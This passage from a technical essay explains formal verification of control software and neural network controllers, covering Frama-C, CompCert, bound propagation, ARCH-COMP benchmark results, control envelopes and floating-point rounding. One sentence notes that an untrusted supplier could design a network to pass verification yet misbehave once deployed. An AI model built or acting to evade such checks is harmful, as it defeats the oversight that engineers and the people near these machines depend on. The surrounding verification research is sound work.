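Astrée would also accept the faulty stopping-distance program, because dropping a remainder is normal behaviour in C. To catch that error, engineers have to state what the function is supposed to do. With Frama-C, they write a contract for each function, such as a requirement that it return "accelerate" only if the distance satisfies the rule for real numbers. The tool turns the code and the contract into mathematical statements and passes them to automatic provers. For the faulty program, one of these statements is false, so the proof fails. Urban and Miné describe an avionics project in which the provers proved 95% of the statements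 automatically, and engineers had to help with the rest.

A compiler then translates the C code into machine instructions, and an error in that translation could give the machine code behavior that the proofs ruled out for the source. Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, evidence about source code therefore counts for the machine code only if the compilation is covered too. CompCert is a compiler with a computer-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code does, but it would also preserve errors in the source, such as the faulty division.

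These tools depend on one another. CompCert's guarantee applies only if the source program has no behavior that the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array. Frama-C's proofs about single functions may depend on there being no overflows or invalid pointers. Astrée checks both conditions for the whole program, and CompCert ensures that the properties proved with Astrée and Frama-C also hold for the machine code.

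### Structural coverage and why it fails for networks

Most projects still rely mainly on tests, and they use structural coverage to judge whether they have tested enough. Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised, such as the share of its instructions or branches.

The stopping-distance function has one branch, which chooses between accelerating and braking. Two tests, at 1 m and 5 cm, take both sides of the branch and run every instruction. Both tests pass even with the faulty division, because the error changes the answer only between 0.153 and 0.174 m. As Monniaux and Miné point out, running every instruction doesn't mean that the tests have tried every possible execution.

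Coverage is still useful for hand-written code. Programmers usually add a branch because some situation, such as a failed sensor, needs different treatment. If no test has reached that branch, nobody has tested that situation, and the coverage report shows the gap.

A neural network's code doesn't reflect its behaviour in this way. In a common design, the program multiplies each neuron's inputs by stored weights, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. It does this for every neuron on every input, in loops of fixed length. The only decision that depends on the input is whether a sum is negative. A single input usually produces both positive and negative sums, so one test can reach almost full coverage. For the helicopter network, the measurements from one takeoff would probably be enough.

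The network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are data. Replacing them with random numbers would make the network useless, but the code would stay the same and the coverage would still be close to 100%. The situations that the network treats differently correspond to different combinations of neurons with positive and negative sums. A network with only 50 such neurons can have up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, and each test tries one.

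The other methods carry over only partly to neural networks. Analysis like Astrée's can show that a network's code never overflows, and CompCert can compile that code correctly. But Frama-C needs a contract, and nobody knows how to write a complete one for a network that estimates weight or recognises people.

### What the proofs assume about the plant and the processor

All the evidence about the axis depends on numbers that match the real machine. If AthenaZero's developers had trusted the data sheet, one of its joints would have delivered only 86% of the commanded torque. With the same shortfall in its motor, the stage would brake at 4.3 m/s² instead of 5 m/s², and it could hit the stop at about 0.37 m/s even with a control cycle of 1 millisecond.

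Engineers can allow for variation in braking by assuming the weakest braking they expect over all loads and temperatures. The invariant still holds if the brakes are stronger than assumed. The model also assumes that the sensors report the exact position and speed and that the brakes reach full force immediately. Each simplification needs either a safety margin or a more detailed model.

The proof assumes that the processor finishes every cycle within T, calculates exactly with real numbers and executes each instruction as documented. Astrée partly addresses the arithmetic, since it accounts for rounding and the sizes of the machine's numbers when it checks for run-time errors, but it doesn't show that the rounded stopping distance is still long enough. Engineers need separate timing tools to establish T.

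No proof can show that the model fits the machine. Platzer's *Overview* illustrates this with a verified model of a bouncing ball, which wouldn't make any car safer if its file were renamed "car". A method called ModelPlex uses the proof to derive checks that compare the real machine's behaviour with the model while the machine runs. These checks would fail with a real ball because the model assumes that no energy is lost in a bounce. Another tool, VeriPhy, turns the checks into machine code through a series of computer-checked proofs. For the axis, such a check could detect weak brakes only after they had begun to underperform, when it might be too late to stop.

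Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, measured how often Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving cars, meets the assumptions of a formal proof. Ishii used KeYmaera X to prove that a simplified vehicle stays close to its planned path and can reach its next target point, then ran Autoware on 163 simulated routes through Tokyo and checked the proof's assumptions afterwards on short stretches of driving. With tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the car met all the assumptions and reached its target in 84% of the stretches in a simple simulator and 77% in a more detailed one. It never missed the target when it met all the assumptions. In the remaining stretches, Autoware broke at least one assumption, so the proof did not apply. For example, it occasionally commanded accelerations of up to 2.5 m/s², although its own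 limit was 1 m/s² and the model allowed 1.5 m/s².

Ishii also based the cycle time, T, on observation, setting it to 0.03 seconds, the longest cycle in the recordings. Autoware's settings allowed cycles of up to 0.06 seconds, and a cycle that long would have broken the assumption about T.

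## Verifying a neural network together with the machine it controls

Showing that a neural network stays inside the positioning stage's control envelope requires establishing what the network will do in every state the machine can be in. Tests try only some of those states, so verifiers calculate limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. These limits are usually a little too wide, and in a control loop the excess can grow quickly because each output moves the machine and so helps determine the next input.

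### Bounds on the network alone

Suppose a small network controls a stage whose drive accepts speed commands. The input x is the stage's position in centimetres from its target, and the output u is a speed in centimetres per second. The network has two neurons, each of which replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

p = ReLU(x + 1), q = ReLU(x − 1), u = 1 − p + q

Within 1 cm of the target, u equals −x, so the stage slows down as it approaches. Further away, it moves towards the target at 1 cm/s. Suppose the network must never command more than 1.2 cm/s in either direction from any position between −2 and 2 cm. This network clearly meets the requirement, but nobody could check a network with hundreds of neurons by inspection.

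The simplest mechanical method is interval bound propagation, which pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Since x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, p lies between 0 and 3. Similarly, q lies between 0 and 1. The speed u must then lie between 1 − 3 + 0 = −2 and 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. This range is sound but too wide to prove the requirement. Its lower bound comes from combining p = 3 with q = 0, which cannot happen because p is 3 only at x = 2, where q is 1.

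Linear bound propagation keeps track of such connections by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's sum z can range from −a to b, then ReLU(z) is never above the line b(z + a)/(a + b), and never below the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. For q, the upper line is (x + 2)/4. For p, choosing α = ¼ gives the lower line (x + 1)/4. Therefore

u ≤ 1 − (x + 1)/4 + (x + 2)/4 = 1.25

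The x terms cancel because both lines describe the same position. The same calculation gives a lower limit of −1.25. A bound of 1.25 is much closer to the true limit of 1, but still not below 1.2.

Branch-and-bound closes the gap by splitting the input range and treating each part separately. For positions from 0 to 2 cm, x + 1 is never negative, so p equals x + 1 and needs no approximation. The lines for q then put u between −1 and 0. The other half is a mirror image, so the speed never exceeds 1 cm/s and the proof is complete. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier, α,β-CROWN, that does this for tens of thousands of parts at a time on a graphics processor. Before attempting a proof, it searches for an input that violates the requirement, since one such input would disprove it.

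Solver methods analyze which neurons are on (with a positive sum) and which are off. The example has four combinations. A solver can discard the one with p off and q on, because x can't be below −1 and above 1 at the same time. In the other three, u is 1, −x or −1, all of which meet the requirement. Good solvers record each contradiction they find, so in a larger network they can discard every combination that contains it.

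Even so, the number of combinations can double with each neuron. Verifying networks is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but every known algorithm that is guaranteed to find a counterexample or rule one out takes exponential time in the worst case. This includes branch-and-bound, which is still useful because many networks don't come near the worst case.

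The main contest for these tools is VNN-COMP, which tests networks without any machine attached. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. α,β-CROWN came first, and NeuralSAT, which combines a solver with bounds, came second. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, which seems sensible for tools whose users depend on soundness.

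### Closing the loop

A limit on the speed command doesn't show where the stage will go. Suppose the computer reads the position x every half second and holds the speed u until the next reading, so the next position is x + 0.5u. If the stage starts within 1 cm of its target, u is −x and the distance halves every cycle.

A verifier can track the possible positions by bounding the network's output over the current set of positions, then bounding where the plant can move under those outputs. The result is the starting set for the next cycle. With plain intervals, the first cycle gives speeds from −1 to 1 and next positions from −1.5 to 1.5, which is wider than the starting set.

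| Cycles completed | True range of positions | Range calculated with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 cm | ±1 cm |
| 1 | ±0.5 cm | ±1.5 cm |
| 2 | ±0.25 cm | ±2 cm |
| 3 | ±0.125 cm | ±2.5 cm |

After three cycles, the calculated range is twenty times too wide, and it would soon include any obstacle near the rail. The error arises because the calculation ignores how the stage's speed depends on its position. It includes a stage that is 1 cm from its target and moving away at full speed, although the network would move that stage back toward the target. A better network verifier wouldn't help, because the bounds on the speed are already exact in every cycle.

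If the verifier keeps the formula u = −x instead of a range, the next position is 0.5x and the result is exact. Real networks and plants rarely give such simple formulas, so the tools use polynomial approximations and add a margin for the error. They also have to cover the motion between readings, since a machine can hit something between two safe positions. The margins still tend to grow from cycle to cycle. Splitting the starting set into pieces makes them smaller, but the tool then has to repeat the whole calculation for each piece.

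### What the closed-loop tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for verifying controllers together with models of the machines they control. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues reported on four tools and 12 benchmarks. The networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The requirements cover 0.4 to 40 seconds of operation.

In the navigation benchmark, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within 6 seconds. The organisers supplied two controllers with the same structure, two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other with a method meant to make it robust to uncertainty about the robot's state. CORA proved the robust controller correct in 2.3 seconds and the standard one in 412 seconds.

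The robust controller was also easier for the other tools to verify, but by different margins. The table gives the time for each completed proof, and a dash means the problem isn't listed in the tool's results.

| Problem | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, robust controller | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof | – |
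| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | undecided | – |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | 1 s | undecided | 67 s | 825 s | – |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | 4.1 s | violation |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | undecided | – | undecided | – |

No tool is best on every problem. CORA was about a hundred times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but it couldn't reach a verdict on the double pendulum, which CROWN-Reach solved in about a minute. An undecided result therefore depends as much on the tool as on the controller, and a team with a difficult controller would do well to try several tools.

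The immrax result for the single pendulum has a different cause. The benchmarks specify a computer that reads the state at intervals and holds each command until the next reading. The immrax tool instead assumes that the network responds continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum arrives too late. The other three tools used the specified timing and proved that it arrives in time. The assumption also matters for attitude control, where the competition report's table lists a violation for immrax but its text describes a successful proof.

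Assumptions about people can also reverse a result. In one benchmark, a set of networks advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations. The tools run on this benchmark fixed the choice in advance. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second avoids a near collision if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a near collision if the pilot always picks the worst one.

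Cart-pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, shows how errors accumulate over many cycles. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering 10 seconds spans 500 cycles, compared with 30 for navigation. CORA was the only tool that succeeded, and only after cutting each radius of the starting set to 40% of the specified value. Because the state has four dimensions, this leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

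For spacecraft docking, simulations suggest that the controller works, but CORA's reachable set grew too large to be useful, and JuliaReach found a proof only after the range of starting velocities was halved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, a speed limit that tightens as the spacecraft gets closer and that doesn't reduce to straight-line bounds. The margin is also small. In the worst starting position, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so overestimating the speed by 2% is enough to prevent a proof.

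Progress on these problems has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) described the same 12 benchmarks a year earlier. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Checking a network against a control envelope

A proof that covers 5 seconds isn't much use for a cruise control, which has to be safe however long the trip is. Teuber and colleagues avoid the time limit with a method called VerSAILLE. It starts from a control envelope already proved safe in differential dynamic logic, which leaves only a property of the network itself to verify.

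For the axis with the end stop, verifying the network means checking that, at every position and speed satisfying the invariant v² ≤ 2b(m − x), it accelerates only if the stopping-distance rule allows it and otherwise brakes fully. If it does, the envelope's proof already covers the network, and the stage never hits the stop. This check doesn't require calculating the stage's motion from cycle to cycle, so no error accumulates. The result still depends on the proof's assumptions, including that the network always finishes within the cycle time T.

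The question contains terms such as v², but the usual network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace each curve with straight segments that leave some margin, and pass the resulting linear questions to an ordinary verifier. The margin can produce false counterexamples, so they check counterexamples exactly. This is feasible because the network reduces to a linear formula in its few inputs once they fix which neurons are on. They also group the questions so that the verifier doesn't analyse the same inputs repeatedly. For aircraft collision avoidance, this left about 19,000 questions instead of the 39 trillion that a simple expansion could have produced.

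The aircraft system uses a separate network for each previous advisory, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues examined eight of these networks for encounters with an aircraft in level flight. They proved two safe, in about 20 minutes each, and found the other six unsafe. In one case, the network's advice changes from a climb to a steep descent, and the aircraft nearly collide 6 seconds later. If the other aircraft is climbing or descending, even the two safe networks can give dangerous advice.

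They got a similar result with a network they trained to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis showed it was unsafe in large parts of its operating range because certain unlikely gusts could make it fail. Ordinary testing would probably have missed this.

VerSAILLE works only if someone has already found and proved an envelope. It also has to check the network over the whole invariant, which is much harder than checking small changes to one input. The largest networks that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 neurons.

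### Learned certificates

If no envelope is available, engineers can look for a Lyapunov function, which generalises the energy V in the elbow proof. It must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every cycle. For the small stage controller, V = x² works. Within 1 cm of the target, each cycle halves x and so cuts V by 75%. At 2 cm, the next position is 1.5 cm, so V falls from 4 to 2.25, about 44%. Between 1 and 2 cm, V falls by at least that much.

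This proves, with no time limit, that the stage stays within 2 cm and settles on its target, although the interval calculation for the same stage couldn't show that it stays within 1 cm. The proof covers a single cycle from every possible state, rather than many cycles from a few states.

For more complicated machines, developers train a second network to act as V. Training doesn't prove that this network meets the conditions on V, so a verifier has to check them afterward. Li and colleagues do this by treating the controller, the plant model and V as one large formula and bounding the change in V over a whole region. Close to the target, V and its change both approach zero, and even tight bounds can't separate them from zero, so engineers allow a small tolerance or exclude a small region around the target. Learned barrier functions work in much the same way, but they don't show that the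 machine reaches a target.

*Vancomycert* (2026), a study of a drug-delivery system, identifies the main difficulty with learned certificates, which is that more expressive certificates are harder to verify. A large network can represent a suitable V for a complicated machine, but its neurons then add to the verification problem. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues found that comparable work on unlimited-time guarantees had not gone beyond 30 neurons. Graphics processors have since made the checks much faster, but the conditions must still hold over the whole region, which gets harder to achieve as the number of state variables grows.

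Both kinds of certificate apply to a model of the plant. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) tries to allow for errors in that model. It compares the real system, with its delays and unmodelled forces, to a trusted reference system and calculates how far apart the two can get. If the reference arm always stays at least 5 cm from an obstacle and the calculated deviation is at most 3 cm, the real arm stays clear as well. The paper applies the method to a single-joint robot arm and a simulated lander. The method requires no change to a trained network, but someone still has to specify how large the delays and other uncertainties can be.

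### Training for verifiability as co-design

The two navigation controllers have the same number of neurons, so the difference in proof time comes from their weights. The robust controller was trained on sets of states instead of single states, and its weights were adjusted according to each whole set. A network trained this way tends to respond similarly to similar states, which keeps the calculated bounds narrow. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 25 pieces for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one.

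Like fitting a steel stop to the elbow, this is co-design because the designer changes the product to make the evidence easier to obtain. Li and colleagues go further and make the verifier part of training. Its bounds are differentiable, so the training program can calculate how each weight affects the worst case and adjust the weights to improve it. For a model of a drone moving in two dimensions, the resulting network took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples alone.

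The choice of hardware also affects the proof. A controller that acts half as often has half as many cycles in which errors can accumulate, but the machine goes longer between corrections. A sensor that measures distance directly can remove the need to reason about images in the proof.

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) built a robot controller around that last idea. A large model interprets camera images and instructions and condenses them into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons receives this list and readings from a safety sensor, such as 11 distances from a laser scanner, and chooses the action. The verifier examines only the small network, but checks it for every possible list. Even if the large model mistakes a chair for a doorway, the small network won't choose a forbidden action in the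 states that the verifier has certified.

Outside the certified states, a runtime shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. With the shield, the robots had no safety violations in any of the three simulated settings. Corsi and colleagues also moved the indoor controller to a real robot without retraining it. The certificate is weaker than the proofs for the axis. It is statistical, so a small part of the certified region may contain unsafe choices. It also depends on the laser scanner, because the small network gets no information about obstacles the scanner misses.

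### Robot policies and the case for partial proofs

The quadrotor controller in ARCH-COMP has about 9,300 weights. SmolVLA, a robot policy designed to be compact, has about 450 million, nearly 50,000 times as many. Corsi and colleagues, who used SmolVLA as one of their large models, consider such policies far beyond what existing verifiers can handle.

According to Teuber and colleagues, some tools can verify much larger networks, with hundreds of thousands of neurons, when they check only whether small changes to a given input alter the result. Such checks cover a tiny fraction of what a robot's camera might capture. The number of inputs is also a problem. Splitting ranges works for a controller with 12 inputs, but even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Tasks such as recognising people also have no complete contract to prove.

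One reply is that engineers don't need to prove the whole policy correct. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that they should choose to verify the parts for which they can state a clear requirement, such as the interface through which a model passes on its decisions. The small network of Corsi and colleagues is one such part. *LEAP* (2026) uses another by defining the valid actions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so that a program can check an action a model proposes before the robot carries it out.

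The argument is convincing for requirements on quantities the machine can measure reliably, such as distance, speed and force. A large policy can then be wrong about almost everything without driving the arm into a wall. The argument is much less convincing where safety depends on what an object is. A limit on force protects the mechanic's fingers but doesn't stop the robot from handing over a live cable instead of a screwdriver.

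Zheng and colleagues accept that a proof about one part helps the whole system only if someone also justifies its assumptions. For a robot, many of those assumptions concern perception, which the proof leaves out. They propose that perception software report how uncertain it is, and report "unknown" in conditions it was not designed for. So far this is mostly a research programme. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) finds that researchers have yet to apply such divide-and-conquer methods to learned policies at the scale that practical robots need.

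## Rounding errors between the proof and the processor

A proof that a network stays inside its control envelope usually treats every number as exact. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. A processor stores each number in a limited number of bits and rounds most results to fit. The machine therefore runs a slightly different controller from the one in the proof, and the proof covers it only if someone has also bounded the difference.

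### Floating-point and fixed-point numbers

Most computers use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two. Some bits hold the leading digits and others hold the power of two that scales them. The common 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, the 32-bit format 24 and the 16-bit format 11. Rounding errors grow with the size of the number. In the 32-bit format, the result of each operation is normally off by at most one part in 2²⁴ (about 17 million).

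Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In exact arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1. In the 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54 binary digits, so the processor rounds it to 2⁵³ and returns 0 after the subtraction. If it subtracts first, it returns 1. A neuron may add hundreds of products, some of them large and of opposite sign, so the order of additions also changes results in networks, though by smaller amounts.

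Fixed-point numbers are integers with an agreed position for the binary point. With 8 bits after the point, 0.4 becomes 102, which stands for 102/256, or about 0.398. Dropping the remaining digits introduces an error of less than 1/256, whatever the size of the number. Addition is exact as long as the sums fit, so the order of addition doesn't matter, but multiplication produces extra digits that the processor has to drop. The range is narrow, and a number outside it overflows, as Ariane 5's horizontal speed did.

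Harikishan (2024) explains in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems under Precision Errors* that small embedded computers often have no circuits for floating-point arithmetic. Developers therefore train a network in floating point and then convert it to fixed point. This conversion is a form of quantisation, which means storing and computing a network's numbers with fewer bits. It saves time and chip area but makes the rounding errors larger.

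### The Patriot's clock

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to how the battery's computer converted the time.

Once the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. It then processed radar signals only from that area, called the range gate. The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, and the computer converted this count to seconds in 24-bit registers.

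One tenth has no finite form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. Cutting it off after 23 binary places loses about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the loss adds up to 0.34 seconds, which agrees with GAO's figures.

| Time running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
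| 100 hours | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

After about 20 hours, the target was outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The designers had expected the Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The Army corrected the software, but nobody used the data to work out how long a battery could safely run. A message warned users of "very long run times" but did not define them. Restarting the system took about 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

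The error in each tick was harmless, and an hour-long test would hardly have shown it. The total became dangerous because the errors all had the same sign and nothing corrected them. Most rounding errors in a control loop don't build up like this. If rounding makes the elbow's torque slightly too low in one cycle, the encoder measures the resulting angle and the next command compensates. Quantities that the software accumulates without a fresh measurement, such as elapsed time, need an error bound that covers the longest time the machine will run.

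### When the order of operations is unknown

If a verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, its range is certain to contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this theoretical soundness. Practical soundness requires the range to contain the number that the deployed network computes, with all its rounding. They prove that interval analysis and its variants can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

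A verifier can miss the deployed program's result if it does the same arithmetic in a different order. For example, if the verifier computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ by subtracting first, each step is exact and it reports a range from 1 to 1, which is correct for real numbers. The deployed program adds first and gets 0 because of rounding. If the verifier had also added first, its first step would have given a range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, and its second a range from 0 to 2, which contains both answers.

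Bounds of this kind therefore hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same number format and the same order of operations. The order is often unknown, because a software library may split a long sum among several processor cores and add the partial sums as they arrive. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five ways of running the same image-recognition network, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. The rounding errors usually differed between the five. For each, Jia and Rinard looked for pairs of nearly identical images that the network classified differently, although a verifier had ruled this out. An untrusted supplier can also design a network to pass verification but misbehave in a particular deployment.

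One remedy is a bound that holds for every order. If a neuron adds n products and each operation has a relative error of at most u, then, apart from a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero, the sum is wrong by at most

[(1 + u)ⁿ − 1] × (sum of the products' absolute values)

For 256 inputs, the factor in square brackets is about 0.000015 in the 32-bit format and 0.13 in the 16-bit format. Murray carries such errors through the network layer by layer and subtracts the total from the margin by which the classifier's answer outscores the others. If the remaining margin is large enough, the classifier gives the same answer for every input within a chosen distance, even with rounding errors. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but only for sums computed in sequence.

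Allowing for 32-bit rounding lowered the share of certified test inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points for five of six classifiers. For the sixth, which classifies small colour photographs, the share fell from 46% to 19%. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised it to 33%. The method certified no test inputs in the 16-bit format.

Much of this loss arises because the bound is conservative. For three ordinary 32-bit networks, Murray also searched for real failures in certificates that ignore rounding. The search found none among the test images at the distances people normally use. It found failures only with specially chosen inputs and distances of about two millionths or less. The guarantee is still worth having, because a certificate that ignores rounding looks the same whether the errors are tiny or large. Murray's theory doesn't yet cover the specialised arithmetic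 of many AI accelerators.

Another approach is to analyse the network's code as an ordinary program, including every rounding step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight program verifiers on 912 neural network verification problems. It reports that, without added models of the mathematical library, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, while CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones. Neither result would be good enough for a controller that has to be proved safe.

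### A robot, a wall and no room for error

A more practical option for controllers is to prove that the machine stays safe despite errors up to a certain size, then write code whose errors are smaller than that. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) does this by extending VerSAILLE, the method that checks a network against a proved envelope.

The main example is a robot at distance p from a wall. At least once every T seconds, it chooses a speed v towards the wall, and it can't reverse. The envelope allows any speed for which Tv ≤ p, so p can't fall below zero before the next choice. In exact arithmetic, this keeps the robot safe indefinitely. But when the robot is touching the wall, the only speed allowed is exactly zero, so any positive error causes a collision.

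Stopping earlier doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the robot aims to stop 1 metre from the wall and chooses its speed once a second, but the speed can come out 1 millimetre per second too high. In the worst case, it moves forward 1 millimetre each cycle, can't reverse to make up for it, and reaches the wall after 1,000 cycles.

Teuber and colleagues describe the situation as a game between a good "Demon", who chooses the control actions, and a bad "Angel", who chooses errors of up to δ. The envelope is robust if Demon always has an allowed action that keeps the machine safe whatever Angel does. They test this with a formula about real numbers. An envelope that passes is robust, but one that fails may be robust too.

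Teuber and colleagues repair the envelope by letting the robot reverse. It may now choose any speed between −V and V, still with Tv ≤ p. At the wall, Demon has to choose −δ or less, so that the robot doesn't move forward even if Angel adds the full δ. Demon also has to stay at least δ above −V, or an error could push the robot over its speed limit. Both are possible only if δ is at most V/2, and they prove the envelope robust for errors up to that size. If there is a second wall behind the robot, the walls must also be at least 2δT apart. The repair also changes the hardware, since the robot now needs a drive that can reverse.

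A robust envelope guarantees only that a safe action exists. The controller still has to choose it. In the example, a simple formula stands in for the network:

v = M − 100/(p + 10)

With distances in metres, times in seconds, T = 1 and V = 10, setting M to 10 means the formula gives a speed of exactly zero at the wall, which is safe only in exact arithmetic. Teuber and colleagues lower M to 9.5, so that the robot backs away from the wall at 0.5 m/s. If the sensor then overestimates the distance to the wall by 0.25 m, the formula gives −0.256 m/s. Even if a further error adds 0.25 m/s, the robot still moves away from the wall at 0.006 m/s.

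A KeYmaera X proof shows that the robot stays safe at every distance from 0 to 100 m, with sensor errors of up to 0.25 m and speed errors of up to 0.25 m/s. Allowing for these errors makes the robot settle about half a metre from the wall even when there are none.

### From a tolerance to code

Engineers can use the tolerance to work out how many bits the code needs. Teuber and colleagues use Daisy, a tool that generates fixed-point code and calculates a limit on its rounding error for every input in a given range. With 32 bits for each number, the limit for the robot's formula is about 0.000005 m/s, nearly 50,000 times smaller than the proof requires. That version takes 68 clock cycles on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits.

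Mixed-precision tuning gives variables different bit lengths. If they all share one length and one variable needs an extra bit, every variable gets it. Daisy first increases a common length until the code meets the error limit. It then shortens groups of variables separately and keeps the changes that still meet the limit. For the robot, this produced code that uses at most 17 bits and takes 30 cycles. The design software calculated both cycle counts, and they have not been measured on a chip.

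Tuning helped much less with real networks. Teuber and colleagues applied the method to two cruise controls and two aircraft collision avoidance networks.

| Controller | Verification, exact numbers | Verification, with errors | Bits, same for all | Total bits saved by tuning | Cycles after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 | 3.7% | 567 |
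| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 32 | 2.1% | 579 |
| Collision avoidance, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 | 6.2% | 655 |
| Collision avoidance, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 | 5.2% | 656 |

The first cruise control has 256 neurons, and VerSAILLE had already proved it safe in exact arithmetic. The published envelope was not robust, because it treated a situation as safe as long as full braking would avoid a crash. In the tightest situations, the car therefore had to brake at exactly its maximum. Teuber and colleagues changed the envelope, proved the new version robust, and then verified the same network against it. The stage with the end stop needs a similar allowance for weak brakes, since a worn brake pad can invalidate such a proof, as a rounding error can.

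The second cruise control has one output each for full braking, no acceleration and full acceleration, and it chooses the action with the largest output. When the two largest outputs are almost equal, even a tiny error can change the choice, so the fixed-point code cannot match the exact network everywhere, however many bits it uses. The proof shows that errors of up to 0.01 change the choice only where both actions are safe.

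The collision avoidance networks are the two that VerSAILLE had proved safe for encounters with an aircraft in level flight. According to Daisy's worst-case analysis, they need 42 bits, an awkward length for a processor built around 32-bit numbers. They might behave safely with fewer, because worst-case error estimates tend to widen as errors pass through many layers.

### Proofs for a limited time

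The method needs a proved envelope, which many machines don't have. *Towards Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Harikishan, Ghosh and Lohar, presents Nexus, a tool that works without one but guarantees safety only for a limited time. Nexus combines two existing programs. The first calculates the reachable set with a fixed error added to the network's output in every control cycle. If the machine stays safe with that error, the second generates fixed-point code that keeps its rounding error below that amount.

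In tests on 12 controllers, Nexus proved seven safe with an allowed error of 0.001 and eight with an allowed error of 0.00001. The eighth drives a small car up a hill, and the analysis found it unsafe with the larger error. Nexus generated code for five of the seven controllers proved safe with the larger error, and for seven of the eight proved safe with the smaller one. It took about 66 seconds for the hill-climbing car and less than 20 seconds for each of the others.

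Nexus can report "infeasible" because of its settings, even when suitable code exists. For a cruise controller with five hidden layers, it found no code with an error below 0.001 but found code with an error below 0.00001, which satisfies both limits. The search for the looser limit had started with fewer bits after the binary point.

Both methods verify the network with exact numbers and limit the code's deviation separately. Verifying the quantised network directly would avoid the extra margin, but Teuber and colleagues note that this problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to be harder than the NP-complete problem of verifying a network with exact numbers. Existing tools for quantised networks also can't handle the curved conditions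 that envelopes contain, such as v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

### Rounding compared with sensor and motor errors

With 32-bit floating-point numbers, rounding a torque of 30 newton-metres changes it by at most about two millionths of a newton-metre. The AthenaZero motor whose data sheet overstated its performance would have fallen about 4 newton-metres short. For most controllers that use 32-bit numbers, engineers will gain far more by measuring the motor than by refining the arithmetic.

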